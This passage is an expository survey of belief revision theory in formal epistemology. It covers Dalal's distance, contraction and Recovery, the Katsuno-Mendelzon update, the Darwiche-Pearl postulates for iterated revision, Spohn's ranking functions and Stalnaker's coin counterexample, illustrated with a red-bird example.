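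If the agent believes that the animal is a red bird, we start from w1. The red non-bird, w3, differs from w1 in one respect, and w4 differs in two. When the expert says that the animal is not a bird, w3 is the closest world that fits, so the agent still believes that the animal is red. If she had believed only that it was a bird, we would start from w1 and w2. Since w3 is one step from w1 and w4 is one step from w2, both would become accessible, and she would still have no view on its colour. In both cases her view on the colour stays the same, as we would expect if colour has nothing to do with species. Dalal also proves that this rule satisfies the AGM postulates.

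The count gives every basic sentence equal weight. If someone who believes that the animal is a red bird hears only that it is not a red bird, w2 and w3 are equally close, so she cannot say whether she was wrong about the species or the colour. She still concludes that she was right about one of them, because w4 is further away, even if she saw the animal in bad light and could easily have been wrong about both. Equal weights suit an agent who trusts her judgement of colour and species equally, but not one who trusts one of them more.

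The result also depends on which sentences we treat as basic. Suppose we replace "red" with "matching", which is true of red birds and of non-birds that are not red. With "bird" and "matching" we can describe the same four worlds, and "red" becomes a compound, equivalent to "it is a bird if and only if it is matching". Now w1 and w4 differ only in whether the animal is a bird, while w1 and w3 differ in both basic sentences. So an agent who believed the animal was a red bird, and learns that it is not a bird, now concludes that it is not red. Dalal counts every basic sentence equally to avoid bias, but choosing the basic sentences already involves a judgment about which facts can vary independently. We can plausibly answer that "red" is a natural property and "matching" is not, but then the measure depends on a view about properties that logic cannot supply.

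Lehmann, Magidor and Schlechta (1999), in *Distance Semantics for Belief Revision*, allow any distance that takes values on an ordered scale and makes each world closest to itself. The distance need not be the same in both directions. For example, a test might almost never classify a bird as a non-bird but often classify a non-bird as a bird. After revision by p, the new accessible worlds are the p-worlds at the smallest distance from any of the old ones. With finitely many worlds, this rule satisfies the AGM postulates. A single distance function also determines how the agent would revise any belief set, whereas the postulates do not connect her revisions of different belief sets. Dalal's count is one such distance. Another puts any two different worlds at distance 1, so all the worlds the agent has ruled out are equally far away.

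### A rule that forgets almost everything

With that last distance, she accepts every world where the evidence is true whenever it contradicts her beliefs. Jin and Thielscher (2006), in *Iterated Belief Revision, Revised*, state the rule in terms of belief sets:

K\*p = K + p if K does not contain "not p"; otherwise K\*p contains only p and its consequences.

Under full meet revision, which Rott calls amnesic, an agent who learns that one of her beliefs is false loses every belief that does not follow from the news. Suppose she knows her own name and believes that her train is on time. If she then hears that the train is late, she forgets her name.

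Yet the rule satisfies all eight AGM postulates. It comes from a plausibility ordering that has her accessible worlds on top and all other worlds tied below them, so the representation theorem applies. Inclusion and Vacuity protect her beliefs only when the evidence is compatible with them, and then she does not have to lose any. Rott concludes that theorists who describe minimal change as the foundation of the AGM theory, as Rott once did, are mistaken about their own theory. Rott takes no position on the separate question of whether people should be conservative about their beliefs.

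Theorists can try to locate minimal change in the ordering, since the agent moves to the most plausible worlds where the evidence is true, and these can be thought of as the closest. Rott replies that the representation theorem provides an ordering but does not show that it measures closeness. Reversing the part of the ordering below the accessible worlds gives another revision operation that satisfies the postulates, but under it the agent moves to the worlds that used to be furthest away among those where the evidence is true.

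Another version of the principle is that she should give up her least entrenched beliefs. A belief is more entrenched the further down the ordering we have to go to find a world where it is false. Rott gives a case where she does the opposite. Translated to the animal example, she believes that the animal is a red bird and ranks the worlds in the order w1, w2, w3, w4. "It is red" is first false at w2, and "if it is red, it is a bird" is first false at w3, so the conditional is more entrenched. Together they imply that the animal is a bird, so she has to give up at least one when the expert says that it is not. She moves to w3, where she keeps "it is red" and gives up the conditional. Her reaction is reasonable because "it is red" is less entrenched only because of w2, which the expert's evidence has excluded.

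Perhaps only true beliefs are worth keeping, so an agent should lose as few of them as possible. Rott proves that she would then end up with a view on everything, as under maxichoice. Correcting a mistake can also make her lose true beliefs. Suppose w3 is the actual world, and an agent who believes that the animal is a bird learns that it is not and comes to consider only w3 and w4 possible. She loses the false belief "it is a bird", but also the true belief "it is a bird or it is red". The same happens whenever true evidence p contradicts her beliefs, unless she ends up believing every truth. If t is a truth she does not come to believe, she has lost the true belief "not p, or t".

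### Relevance

A woman who revises her beliefs about her train shouldn't forget her own name. In 1999 the logician Rohit Parikh proposed a postulate to prevent such losses of unrelated beliefs. If two sentences with no basic sentences in common together sum up an agent's beliefs, and the evidence uses only the basic sentences of one of them, the agent should revise that part of her beliefs and leave the other part unchanged.

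We can split the belief that the animal is a red bird into "it is a bird" and "it is red". If she learns that it is not a bird, she should still believe it is red, which takes her to w3. If she instead learns that it is not red, she should move to w2. So w4 has to rank below both w2 and w3, and only three of the thirteen possible rankings satisfy this. The forgetful rule's ranking is not one of them, but Dalal's is, because changing a fact unrelated to the evidence only increases the distance.

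However, Parikh's postulate determines relevance from the belief set, which may not show which beliefs depend on each other. Suppose Abe and Bob both believe that the party will support the steel subsidy and that Smith will vote for it. These beliefs can be expressed in two sentences with no propositional variables in common, so if the men learn that the party will oppose the subsidy, the postulate requires both to keep believing that Smith will vote for it. This is right for Abe, but Bob expected Smith to vote for it only because he thought she would follow the party. Similarly, someone whose only belief about an animal is that it is a bird may think that few animals other than birds are red. If she learns that it is not a bird, the postulate forbids her to conclude that it is not red.

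We could avoid this by applying the postulate to an agent's basic beliefs, since Bob's both mention the party and so do not split in the required way. But relevance would then depend on the agent's reasons, which the belief set does not record.

### Giving up a belief

An agent may also give up a belief without accepting its negation. The contraction K ÷ p is what remains of K after she gives up p. She loses beliefs and gains none, so her old accessible worlds stay accessible and at least one world where p is false becomes accessible.

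The Levi identity, named after Isaac Levi, defines revision in terms of contraction:

K\*p = (K ÷ not p) + p.

Under the Levi identity, to accept that the animal is not a bird, she first gives up the belief that it is a bird and then adds that it is not. Suppose she considers w1 and w2 possible and ranks w4 above w3. Giving up "bird" adds arrows to w4 (rewiring), and accepting "not a bird" then removes the arrows to w1 and w2 (refinement).

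We can also define contraction in terms of revision, by letting K ÷ p be the set of beliefs that K shares with K\*(not p). After an agent gives up p, her accessible worlds are then her old ones plus those that would be accessible if she learned that p was false. Dalal's method revises beliefs without contracting them first, so Dalal argues that contraction need not be the more basic operation.

Contraction might seem a better place for minimal change, since there are no gains to weigh against the losses. But the smallest loss comes from adding a single world, which is maxichoice again. AGM instead limit the loss with the postulate of Recovery:

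K is a subset of (K ÷ p) + p.

Recovery requires that if an agent gives up p and then accepts it again, she gets all her old beliefs back. So giving up p can make only worlds where p is false newly accessible, because any new world where p is true would still be accessible after she accepted p again. Recovery does not limit how many worlds she adds where p is false, so full meet contraction satisfies it too.

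The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Recovery the most debated postulate of belief change and gives a counterexample. The narrator has read in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A friend then says that the book is a novel, so the narrator gives up the belief that Cleopatra had a child. Later a reliable source says that she did have a child. The narrator should accept this without returning to the belief that she had a son and a daughter.

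In the four possible worlds, Cleopatra had both a son and a daughter, only a son, only a daughter, or neither. At first only "both" is accessible. "She had a child" is false only at "neither", so Recovery lets the narrator add only that world. The narrator then believes that Cleopatra had a son if and only if she had a daughter, and after learning from the reliable source that she had a child, is left with only "both". A sensible narrator would also have added the two worlds with one child.

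One way to save Recovery is to say that the narrator gives up more than one belief. The news about the novel undermines "she had a son" and "she had a daughter" separately. Giving up each belief can add worlds where it is false, so all four worlds can become accessible even though each step satisfies Recovery. But the narrator then has to remember which beliefs came from the book, and the belief set does not contain this information. The case also weakens the first premise of the argument for minimal change, since a belief is not worth keeping once the only reason for it is gone.

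Hans Rott and Maurice Pagnucco studied a form of contraction that drops Recovery, called severe withdrawal. To give up p, the agent finds the most plausible worlds where p is false and accepts every world at least as plausible. If the narrator ranks the worlds with one child above the world with none, all four worlds become accessible. An objection in the Encyclopedia is that unrelated beliefs now affect each other. Suppose a scholar believes that her car is parked in front of the house and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*. If the most plausible worlds without the car there are more plausible than any where someone else wrote the play, she cannot give up her belief about Shakespeare without also giving up her belief about the car. If the order is reversed, she cannot give up her belief about the car without also giving up her belief about Shakespeare. According to the Encyclopedia, finding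 a plausible contraction of belief sets that violates Recovery is an open problem.

### Adding arrows without an ordering

Belardinelli and Zhang (2026), in *Belief Contraction in Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, contract beliefs by adding arrows directly to the accessibility relation. In their example, Alice believes that she locked her office until Bob tells her that the door might be open. They call this a hedged announcement. When the agent hears that p might be false,

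new R(w) = R(w) together with every world where p is false, if she believes p at w;

new R(w) = R(w), if she does not.

The second line applies to agents who already had doubts about p. If they also added every world where p is false, they would lose other beliefs for no reason.

Belardinelli and Zhang argue that the usual models of events with plausibility orderings cannot represent Alice's reaction. In these models the event has its own ordering, which takes priority, and the old ordering of the worlds only breaks ties. If one world was more plausible than another before the event, they cannot become equally plausible after it. So Alice can switch from believing that the door is closed to believing that it is open, but she cannot suspend judgment. We could make the worlds equally plausible by changing the ordering directly instead of combining it with an event.

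Their rule adds every world where p is false, so it is a full meet contraction and loses as much as the forgetful rule. Suppose someone believes that the animal is a red bird and hears that it might not be a bird. She adds w3 and w4, the worlds where it is not a bird, to w1, so she gives up "red" as well as "bird". Apart from the tautology, she still believes only "if it is a bird, it is red".

The rule doesn't avoid the Cleopatra problem either. Belardinelli and Zhang note that contracting by p and then expanding by p does not always restore the original model. But if p is a plain fact that the agent believed, contraction adds only worlds where p is false, and arrow deletion removes exactly those worlds when she accepts p again. Her old beliefs about the facts come back, including that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter.

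Belardinelli and Zhang impose no conditions on the accessibility relation, and contraction can destroy conditions that it satisfied before. For example, the S5 observer at w1 knows that the animal is a bird. If she hears that it might not be, she then has arrows from w1 to all four worlds. At w3 she never believed that it was a bird, so her arrows from w3 still go only to w3 and w4. The relation is no longer Euclidean, because w1 has arrows to w1 and w3 but w3 has none to w1.

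### When the world has changed

All these measures are for evidence about an unchanged world. Katsuno and Mendelzon argue in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992) that the AGM postulates do not suit news that the world has changed, which calls for a world-change update. In their best-known example, someone believes that, of a book and a magazine, one is on the table and the other is on the floor, but she does not know which is which. She then learns, in one of two ways, that the book is on the table.

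If a friend looks into the room and sees the book on the table, this is evidence about an unchanged world. The evidence is compatible with what she believes, so she removes the world where only the magazine is on the table and concludes that the magazine is on the floor.

If instead a robot was sent in to put the book on the table, she should not draw this conclusion. If the book was already there, nothing has changed and the magazine is on the floor. If the magazine was on the table, both are there now. So she should have no view on where the magazine is.

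We can get both answers from Dalal's distance. The table gives the distance from each accessible world to each world where the book is on the table.

| Accessible world | To "only the book is on the table" | To "both are on the table" |
|---|---|---|
| Only the book is on the table | 0 | 1 |
| Only the magazine is on the table | 2 | 1 |

For revision we take the smallest number in the whole table, which is 0, so "only the book" becomes the one accessible world. For a world-change update we take the smallest number in each row, so both worlds become accessible. In general, for news p,

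revision: new R(w) = the p-worlds closest to R(w) as a whole;

world-change update: new R(w) = the p-worlds closest to u, collected over every u in R(w).

Revision drops an accessible world if another one fits the new information better. A world-change update takes every accessible world into account, because any of them might be the one the robot acted on.

### Which postulates differ

World-change update violates Vacuity. "The book is on the table" was compatible with her beliefs, but she ends up with an accessible world, "both are on the table", that was not accessible before. Katsuno and Mendelzon replace Vacuity with the weaker requirement that her beliefs do not change if she already believes the news. They also replace Subexpansion with two weaker conditions:

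- if she would believe q after the news that p, and p after the news that q, then both pieces of news have the same effect;
- if she would believe r after the news that p, and also after the news that q, then she would believe it after the news that "p or q".

Closure, Success, Extensionality and Superexpansion hold for both revision and world-change updates. Consistency also holds for both if the agent's initial beliefs are consistent. If she has no accessible worlds, a world-change update has no worlds to start from, so her beliefs stay inconsistent, whereas revision can make them consistent again.

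Bonanno (2026), in *The logic of KM belief update*, extends the translation into belief and conditionals to these postulates. In that translation, Vacuity was

if not B(not p), and B(p → q), then B(p > q).

The weaker requirement for a world-change update becomes

if B(p), then B(q) if and only if B(p > q).

Let p be "the book is on the table" and q be "the magazine is on the floor". The agent believes that only one of the two things is on the table, so she believes p → q. She also does not believe that p is false, so revision requires B(p > q). The axiom for world-change update does not apply, because she does not yet believe p. Bonanno proves that every axiom for world-change update is a theorem of the logic of revision, so formally revision is a special case of update.

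Katsuno and Mendelzon also have a stronger version, which requires Subexpansion only for agents with one accessible world. Bonanno extends the requirement to all agents and concludes that the two theories then differ only in the two axioms above. But the extension removes the difference entirely, because Vacuity is the special case of Subexpansion where the first piece of news is a tautology. The robot case shows that Vacuity is wrong when the world has changed, so Subexpansion should be limited to the single-world case, as Katsuno and Mendelzon had it.

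Their other postulates are also in dispute. Herzig and Rifi, in *Propositional belief base update and minimal change*, examine ten update operations from the literature and find that most of them violate most of the postulates. They argue that all but one of the violated postulates are undesirable. They also argue that news of the form "p or q" should not turn into "p or q, but not both", as it can under Dalal's distance. If both the book and the magazine are on the floor, and the robot has orders to put at least one of them on the table, the closest worlds are those where it moves only one. But the robot may have moved both, and the orders give no reason to rule that out.

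### What each kind of change assumes

"The book is on the table" is the same sentence whether a friend reports it or a robot makes it true, so the agent has to decide whether she is learning about an unchanged world or about a change in it. The expert's statement that the animal is not a bird could in principle mean that a bird has turned into something else. The agent rejects this reading because of her beliefs about which things change.

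Friedman and Halpern, in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II*, make such views explicit. They replace worlds with histories, which describe how things are at each moment, and give the agent an initial plausibility measure on them. When she observes something, she rules out the histories that do not fit the observation and believes what is true in the most plausible ones left. Revision and world-change update both work this way but start from different assumptions. In revision, she is certain that the sentences she uses never change their truth value, while in world-change update they can change, but she prefers histories in which abnormal events happen as late as possible.

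This second assumption is often unreasonable. Suppose she believes on Monday that the magazine is on the floor, hears some unrelated news on Tuesday, and learns on Wednesday that the magazine is on the table. In a world-change update, she concludes that someone moved it after Tuesday's news, though they could just as easily have moved it on Monday night. She also never considers that she might have been wrong on Monday.

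Friedman and Halpern point out that revision allows the world to change, as long as the sentences keep their truth values. "The book is on the table" can become false, but "the book is on the table at noon" cannot. If every sentence includes a time, a world-change update comes very close to satisfying the AGM postulates, except that the agent may be unable to compare some histories. For example, suppose the robot goes in after noon and finishes by one o'clock, and the agent considers two histories possible. In one, the book is on the table at noon and at one. In the other, only the magazine is there at noon, and the book and the magazine are both there at one. The news that the book is on the table at one is true in both histories, so she keeps both and has nothing to revise.

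Both kinds of change also assume that the agent learns nothing from an observation except the sentence itself. Friedman and Halpern give the example of a trekker in Nepal who observes that it is raining in Boston. She learns about the weather, but also that Nepal probably has cable television. To represent this, the worlds have to include how she came to make the observation as well as what she observed.

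## Repeated revision

The AGM postulates leave open how an agent should rank the worlds after she receives a piece of evidence, and she needs that new ranking when more evidence arrives. Suppose she believes that the animal is a bird and thinks that colour has nothing to do with species, so she ranks w3 (a red non-bird) level with w4 (neither). When she sees that the animal is red, only w1, the red bird, remains accessible. She still has to rank w2, w3 and w4 below it, and the postulates allow all thirteen possible rankings. If the expert then says that the animal is not a bird, she may conclude that it is red, conclude that it is not, or have no view, depending on whether she now ranks w3 above w4, below it or level with it.

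In *On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision*, Darwiche and Pearl (1997) argue that the AGM postulates are too weak to ensure that an agent keeps the conditional beliefs she rationally should. For example, they think an agent who believes an animal is red, and then changes her mind about its species, should still believe it is red, because its colour and species are unrelated. They add four postulates about learning p and then q.

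### The Darwiche-Pearl postulates

| Postulate | Beliefs after learning p and then q | Ordering after learning p |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | if q entails p, the same as after learning q alone | the worlds where p is true keep their order among themselves |
| C2 | if q entails "not p", the same as after learning q alone | the worlds where p is false keep their order among themselves |
| C3 | they include p, if she would believe p after learning q alone | a p-world that ranked above a non-p-world still does |
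| C4 | they do not include "not p", unless she would believe "not p" after learning q alone | a p-world that ranked at least as high as a non-p-world still does |

C1 covers evidence that becomes more specific. If an agent learns that the animal is a bird and then that it is a red bird, the first report makes no difference to her final beliefs. C2 covers evidence that contradicts earlier evidence, and requires her to respond as if she had never received the earlier evidence. C3 and C4 ensure that learning p never makes her less inclined to believe p later.

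Darwiche and Pearl proved that, given the AGM postulates, each condition in the middle column is equivalent to the one on its right. For C1, take two worlds where p is true, and let q be a sentence true at exactly those two. Her reaction to q shows how she ranks them. Since q entails p, C1 requires her to react to q the same way whether or not she has learned p first, so learning p cannot have changed how she ranks the two worlds. Conversely, if learning p leaves the order of the p-worlds unchanged, then the most plausible q-worlds stay the same for every q that entails p. Similar arguments work for the other three.

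In the example, C2 keeps w2 above w4, and C4 keeps w3 at least level with w4. Only four of the thirteen rankings remain:

- w2, then w3, then w4;
- w2 and w3 level, then w4;
- w3, then w2, then w4;
- w2, then w3 and w4 level.

Under the first three, she still believes the animal is red after the expert speaks. Under the last, she has no view on its color, so the four postulates do not guarantee the answer Darwiche and Pearl wanted.

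The postulates do exclude the forgetful rule, under which an agent who learns that one of her beliefs is false keeps only what follows from the new information. Jin and Thielscher prove that this rule satisfies C1, C3 and C4 but violates C2. Suppose an agent believes only that an animal is a bird or red. She hears that it is a bird, and then that it is not. The forgetful rule leaves her with no view on its colour. If she had heard only the second report, she would have combined it with her original belief and concluded that the animal was red. C2 requires her to reach the same conclusion after hearing both reports.

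### Why revision cannot depend on beliefs alone

C2 contradicts the AGM postulates if the belief set and the evidence together determine the new beliefs. Suppose Ann believes only that the animal is red, so that w1 and w3 are accessible to her. Ben believes only that it is a bird if and only if it is red, so that w1 and w4 are accessible to him. Both learn that it is a bird. This is compatible with what each believes, so by Inclusion and Vacuity only w1 remains accessible to either, and they now have the same belief set.

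Then both learn that it is not a bird. C2 requires each to react as if this were the only news. From this news alone, Ann would have moved from w1 and w3 to w3, and Ben from w1 and w4 to w4. So C2 requires Ann and Ben to react differently to the same evidence, even though they had the same beliefs when they received it.

According to Jin and Thielscher, Michael Freund and Daniel Lehmann first noticed this clash in 1994, after Darwiche and Pearl had published an early version of their postulates. In 1997 Darwiche and Pearl solved the problem by making revision an operation on epistemic states. Ann and Ben then have the same beliefs but different epistemic states, because Ann ranks w3 above w4 and Ben does the reverse.

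The AGM theory may not be at fault, since, as Jin and Thielscher point out, it allows an agent to revise the same beliefs differently at different times. Abhaya Nayak and colleagues kept belief sets but let the operation \* change after every revision. Freund and Lehmann instead gave up C2 and proposed that when evidence contradicts an agent's beliefs, the result should not depend on those beliefs. That restores consistency, but the agent loses even beliefs unrelated to the evidence, unless they come back by default.

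The move to epistemic states also requires a stronger form of Extensionality. Booth and Meyer show that Darwiche and Pearl's version guarantees only that logically equivalent evidence leads to the same beliefs. An agent could still have one ordering after learning "red" and another after learning "it is not the case that it is not red", and so react differently to the expert. Booth and Meyer therefore require equivalent evidence to produce the same ordering.

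### Four revision policies

A revision policy is a rule that turns the old ordering and the evidence p into a new ordering. These four are among the best known:

- **Conditioning** deletes the worlds where p is false and keeps the order of the rest. This is how hard information works.
- **Lexicographic revision** is another name for radical upgrade, which puts all p-worlds above the rest and otherwise keeps the old order.
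- **Natural revision**, also called conservative revision, moves only the most plausible p-worlds to the top and leaves the order of all other worlds as it was. Van Eijck (2008), in *Yet More Modal Logics of Preference Change and Belief Revision*, calls it elite change.
- **Restrained revision**, which Booth and Meyer introduced, also moves the most plausible p-worlds to the top. Among the other worlds, it breaks every tie between a p-world and a non-p-world in favour of the p-world, and changes nothing else.

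In the table, ">" separates more plausible worlds from less plausible ones, and a comma marks a tie. The agent starts with the ordering w1, w2 > w3, w4, learns that the animal is red, and then learns that it is not a bird.

| Policy | After "red" | After "not a bird" | View on colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | w1 > w3 | w3 | red |
| Lexicographic | w1 > w3 > w2 > w4 | w3 > w4 > w1 > w2 | red |
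| Natural | w1 > w2 > w3, w4 | w3, w4 > w1 > w2 | none |
| Restrained | w1 > w2 > w3 > w4 | w3 > w1 > w2 > w4 | red |

Natural revision changes the ordering as little as the AGM postulates allow, so she stops believing that the animal is red when she learns that it isn't a bird. Jin and Thielscher explain that when she sees the colour, she should also come to believe that the animal is red even if it turns out not to be a bird. Natural revision does not give her this conditional belief, so her belief about the colour depends on her belief about the species, although the two were unrelated before. The Darwiche-Pearl postulates allow this because they preserve the conditional beliefs she already has but never require her to form new ones.

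Jin and Thielscher therefore add the Independence postulate:

if she would not believe "not p" after learning q alone, then she believes p after learning p and then q.

The corresponding condition on the ordering is that if a p-world ranked at least as high as a non-p-world before she learned p, it ranks strictly above that world afterwards. This implies C3 and C4. In the example it puts w3 above w4, which excludes the ranking that natural revision produces and leaves the three rankings under which she keeps "red". Booth and Meyer impose the same requirement, and they call a policy admissible if it meets this requirement together with C1 and C2.

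These postulates leave open whether p-worlds that ranked below a non-p-world should now overtake it. Under lexicographic revision all of them do, while under restrained revision only the most plausible p-worlds do, as they must if the agent is to believe p. All other admissible policies lie between these two.

Natural revision can still be right for some evidence. Liberatore (2025), in *Iterated belief revision*, gives the example of a hunter who believes that there is a red bird in a thicket because a postman reported seeing one. When no bird turns up, the hunter has no reason left to believe that anything there is red, because his beliefs about the bird and its colour came from the same report. The agent who sees the animal's colour for herself would still have a reason to believe that it is red.

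### Learning "red" and then "bird"

Suppose instead that the agent starts with the order w2 > w3 > w1 > w4. She believes that the animal is a bird that is not red, and she thinks it is less likely to be a red bird than a red animal of some other kind. She learns that the animal is red, and then that it is a bird.

| Policy | After "red" | After "bird" | View on colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | w3 > w1 | w1 | red |
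| Lexicographic | w3 > w1 > w2 > w4 | w1 > w2 > w3 > w4 | red |
| Natural | w3 > w2 > w1 > w4 | w2 > w3 > w1 > w4 | not red |
| Restrained | w3 > w2 > w1 > w4 | w2 > w3 > w1 > w4 | not red |

Under natural and restrained revision, she ends with the ordering she started with, even though the two pieces of evidence are compatible and together imply that the animal is a red bird. Independence does not rule this out, because she would have believed "not red" if she had learned only that the animal was a bird.

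Nayak and colleagues proposed a stronger postulate, Recalcitrance, which requires an agent who learns p and then q to keep believing p whenever the two are logically compatible. Lexicographic revision satisfies it. Jin and Thielscher think it is too strict. In their example, Alice's parents taught her that nobody who has told a lie is a good person. After a first date with Bob, she believes he is good. Then a reliable friend tells her he is a liar, and she accepts this. Recalcitrance requires her to go on believing that Bob is good and to give up what her parents taught her. It seems at least as reasonable for her to change her mind about Bob.

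The two cases have the same form, with "good" in place of "red" and "liar" in place of "bird". In both, the agent initially thinks the two properties are unlikely to go together. We expect different answers because a clear view of an animal is stronger evidence of its colour than one date is of someone's character. None of the four policies accounts for this difference, because each treats all evidence as equally strong.

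### Spohn's ranks

Wolfgang Spohn proposed a numerical version of the plausibility ordering in 1988. Each world w has a rank κ(w), a whole number that measures how implausible it is, and the accessible worlds are those with rank 0. The rank of a sentence, κ(p), is the lowest rank of any world where p is true. The agent believes p with firmness κ(not p), the lowest rank of any world where p is false.

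Evidence comes with its own firmness m. When she learns p with firmness m, the new rank of w is

κ(w) − κ(p), if p is true at w;

κ(w) − κ(not p) + m, if p is false at w.

The best p-world gets rank 0 and the best non-p-world gets rank m. Differences in rank among the p-worlds stay the same, as do those among the non-p-worlds.

Suppose the agent with the order w2 > w3 > w1 > w4 gives these worlds the ranks 0, 1, 3 and 4. She learns with firmness 3 that the animal is red, and then with firmness 1 that it is a bird.

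| World | Rank at the start | After "red", firmness 3 | After "bird", firmness 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 (red bird) | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| w2 (bird, not red) | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| w3 (red, not a bird) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| w4 (neither) | 4 | 7 | 8 |

At the first step, the lowest rank of a red world is 1, so both red worlds move down by 1. The lowest rank of a non-red world is 0, so both non-red worlds move up by 3. The red bird is then more plausible than the non-red bird, and she ends up believing that the animal is a red bird.

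If she had learned "red" with firmness 1, w2 would have had rank 1 after the first step, ahead of w1 with rank 2, and she would have given up "red" on learning that the animal was a bird. With firmness 2, the two worlds would have tied, and she would have had no view on "red". The same rule can therefore give Alice's answer for weak evidence and the opposite answer for strong evidence. The shift can also represent contraction. If she believes p and we set m to 0, the best p-world and the best non-p-world both have rank 0, so she no longer has a view on p.

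The drawback is that the sizes of the gaps between ranks matter. Two agents with the same ordering can react differently because one puts w1 at rank 3 and the other puts it at rank 2, and it is hard to say what an agent would have to think or do to make one number right and the other wrong.

Spohn's shift can also weaken a belief when new evidence confirms it. If she believes p with firmness 5 and a less reliable source confirms it with firmness 1, her firmness falls to 1. Jin and Thielscher avoid this with a rule they call reinforcement. It shifts the p-worlds as Spohn's does, but adds m to the old ranks of the non-p-worlds, so her firmness rises from 5 to 6. They prove that the rule satisfies C1, C2 and Independence even if the pieces of evidence differ in firmness.

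Camargo (2026), in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision*, compares six rules based on ranks, five of which come from Hans van Ditmarsch. Four leave the ranks of p-worlds unchanged and raise the ranks of non-p-worlds, and one deletes the non-p-worlds. The remaining rule is Spohn's shift with firmness 1. Every rule ends by subtracting the lowest rank from all the ranks, so that some world has rank 0.

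| Rule for worlds where p is false | Fault |
|---|---|
| add 1 to the rank | she may not believe p afterwards |
| raise the rank to 1 if it is 0 | she may not believe p afterwards |
| delete the world | no worlds remain if she later learns "not p" |
| give all of them the same rank, just below the last p-world | learning p and then "not p" erases all earlier differences in rank |
| shift them so that the best has rank 1 | she may become less sure of p |
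| add enough to put all of them below every p-world, keeping their distances | none of the above |

The first two rules violate Success. Suppose w1 and w2 have rank 0 and w3 has rank 1, and she learns that the animal is not a bird. Adding 1 to the ranks of w1 and w2 only raises them to the rank of w3, so she gives up "bird" without accepting "not a bird". Camargo notes that this may be a good model of weak evidence, though it is not AGM revision. The other four rules satisfy Camargo's versions of the AGM postulates, which apply to evidence that the agent does not already know to be false.

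Camargo prefers the last rule, which is lexicographic revision in numerical form. But this rule ranks every p-world above every non-p-world, however weak the evidence for p, so Alice would have to go on believing that Bob is good. Camargo's comparison does not test for this.

### Stalnaker's coins

Robert Stalnaker argued in 2009 that C2 is wrong even for an ideally rational agent. Pacuit, Pedersen and Romeijn (2013), in *When is an example a counterexample?*, describe his counterexample and reply to it. Two fair coins are tossed and placed in separate boxes. Alice reports that coin 1 shows heads, and Bert, independently, that coin 2 shows heads. Then Carla and Dora, who are more reliable than Alice and Bert, report that the coins show tails, Carla for coin 1 and Dora for coin 2. Finally Elmer, the most reliable of all, reports that coin 1 shows heads.

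C2 requires the agent to believe that coin 2 shows heads, although Elmer said nothing about coin 2 and she should apparently go on trusting Dora that it shows tails. The agent learns that both coins show heads, then that both show tails, then that coin 1 shows heads. Elmer's report contradicts the second piece of evidence, so by C2 she must react as if she had never learned it. She would then have believed already that both coins show heads, and Elmer's report would have changed nothing.

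Stalnaker thinks the problem is that C2 makes an agent give up everything she learned from a piece of evidence when later evidence contradicts only part of it. Sébastien Konieczny and Ramón Pino Pérez gave a similar example, which Jin and Thielscher discuss. Someone learns that the adder and the multiplier in a circuit both work, and then that the adder does not. Under C2 she no longer believes that the multiplier works.

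The intuition behind both examples is close to Parikh's relevance postulate, which protects beliefs that have nothing to do with the evidence. An agent who believes TT can split her beliefs into one about each coin, so when she learns that coin 1 shows heads, she should keep her belief about coin 2. *Observations on Darwiche and Pearl's Approach for Iterated Belief Revision* proves that the Darwiche-Pearl postulates are inconsistent with the relevance postulate, and the coins are a simple example. C2 requires an agent who has moved from HH to TT to still rank HH above HT, while relevance requires HT above HH. Dalal's rule, which measures the distance between worlds by counting the facts on which they differ, therefore violates the Darwiche-Pearl postulates too.

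Jin and Thielscher defend C2 by saying that it applies to a single, indivisible piece of evidence. If the adder and the multiplier are separate matters, the agent should learn about them one at a time. This works for the coins under lexicographic revision. If she starts with all worlds equally plausible and revises by the reports from Alice, Bert, Carla and Dora one by one, she ends with the plausibility order TT > HT > TH > HH. Elmer's report then leads her to believe HT, as Stalnaker thinks it should.

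Restrained revision does less well. After Carla's report the order is TH > HH > HT > TT, so when Dora reports tails for coin 2, the agent moves to HT. She has dropped Carla's report because of a report about the other coin. Neither policy covers two witnesses speaking at the same moment, and the theory gives no rule for whether to treat their reports as one piece of evidence or two.

Pacuit and colleagues reply that the example leaves out what the agent believes about the witnesses. They include the reports in the description of each world and give each world a probability. If the witnesses are independent, a false report from Alice or Bert multiplies a world's probability by a small number γ, one from Carla or Dora by γ², and one from Elmer by γ³. The probability of each world is proportional to γ raised to the sum of the exponents for its false reports, so the world with the lowest sum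 is the most probable.

They also consider an agent who thinks that reports made at the same stage tend to be true or false together. For her, the penalty is 2 if one of Alice's and Bert's reports is false and 3 if both are. It is 3 if one of Carla's and Dora's reports is false and 4 if both are. The penalty for a false report from Elmer is still 3.

| World | False reports | Total, independent witnesses | Total, linked witnesses |
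|---|---|---|---|
| HH | Carla, Dora | 4 | 4 |
| HT | Bert, Carla | 3 | 5 |
| TH | Alice, Dora, Elmer | 6 | 8 |
| TT | Alice, Bert, Elmer | 5 | 6 |

The agent should believe HT if the witnesses are independent, as Stalnaker says, but HH if they are linked, as C2 requires, because Elmer has shown that Carla was wrong, which casts doubt on Dora. If γ is infinitely small, the agent is certain of the most probable world, and her beliefs satisfy the AGM postulates in both cases. Pacuit and colleagues conclude that Stalnaker's story is underdescribed, and that the fault may lie in how we apply the theory.

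This shows that a model satisfying the AGM postulates can give Stalnaker's answer, but the result is a weaker defence of C2. In these models the agent learns that Carla reported tails and later that Elmer reported heads. Both can be true, so the later evidence does not contradict the earlier evidence and C2 does not apply. Two reports rarely contradict each other even when their contents do, so C2 would rarely apply if evidence were always modelled this way. Pacuit and colleagues also concede that their agent only conditions on a probability function fixed at the start, which some theorists would not count as genuine belief change. Stalnaker concluded that we can say little about repeated revision without representing the agent's information about her sources.

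C1 has fewer critics, but it is connected to the disputes about a single revision. If the agent whose vague plausibility judgments violated Subexpansion learns that the animal is not a red bird and then that it is not a bird, Vacuity leaves only w3. The second report alone would have left both w3 and w4, and C1 requires the two results to be the same. C1, Inclusion and Vacuity together imply Superexpansion and Subexpansion, so anyone who rejects Subexpansion must also reject C1 or Vacuity.

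### Which orderings an agent can reach

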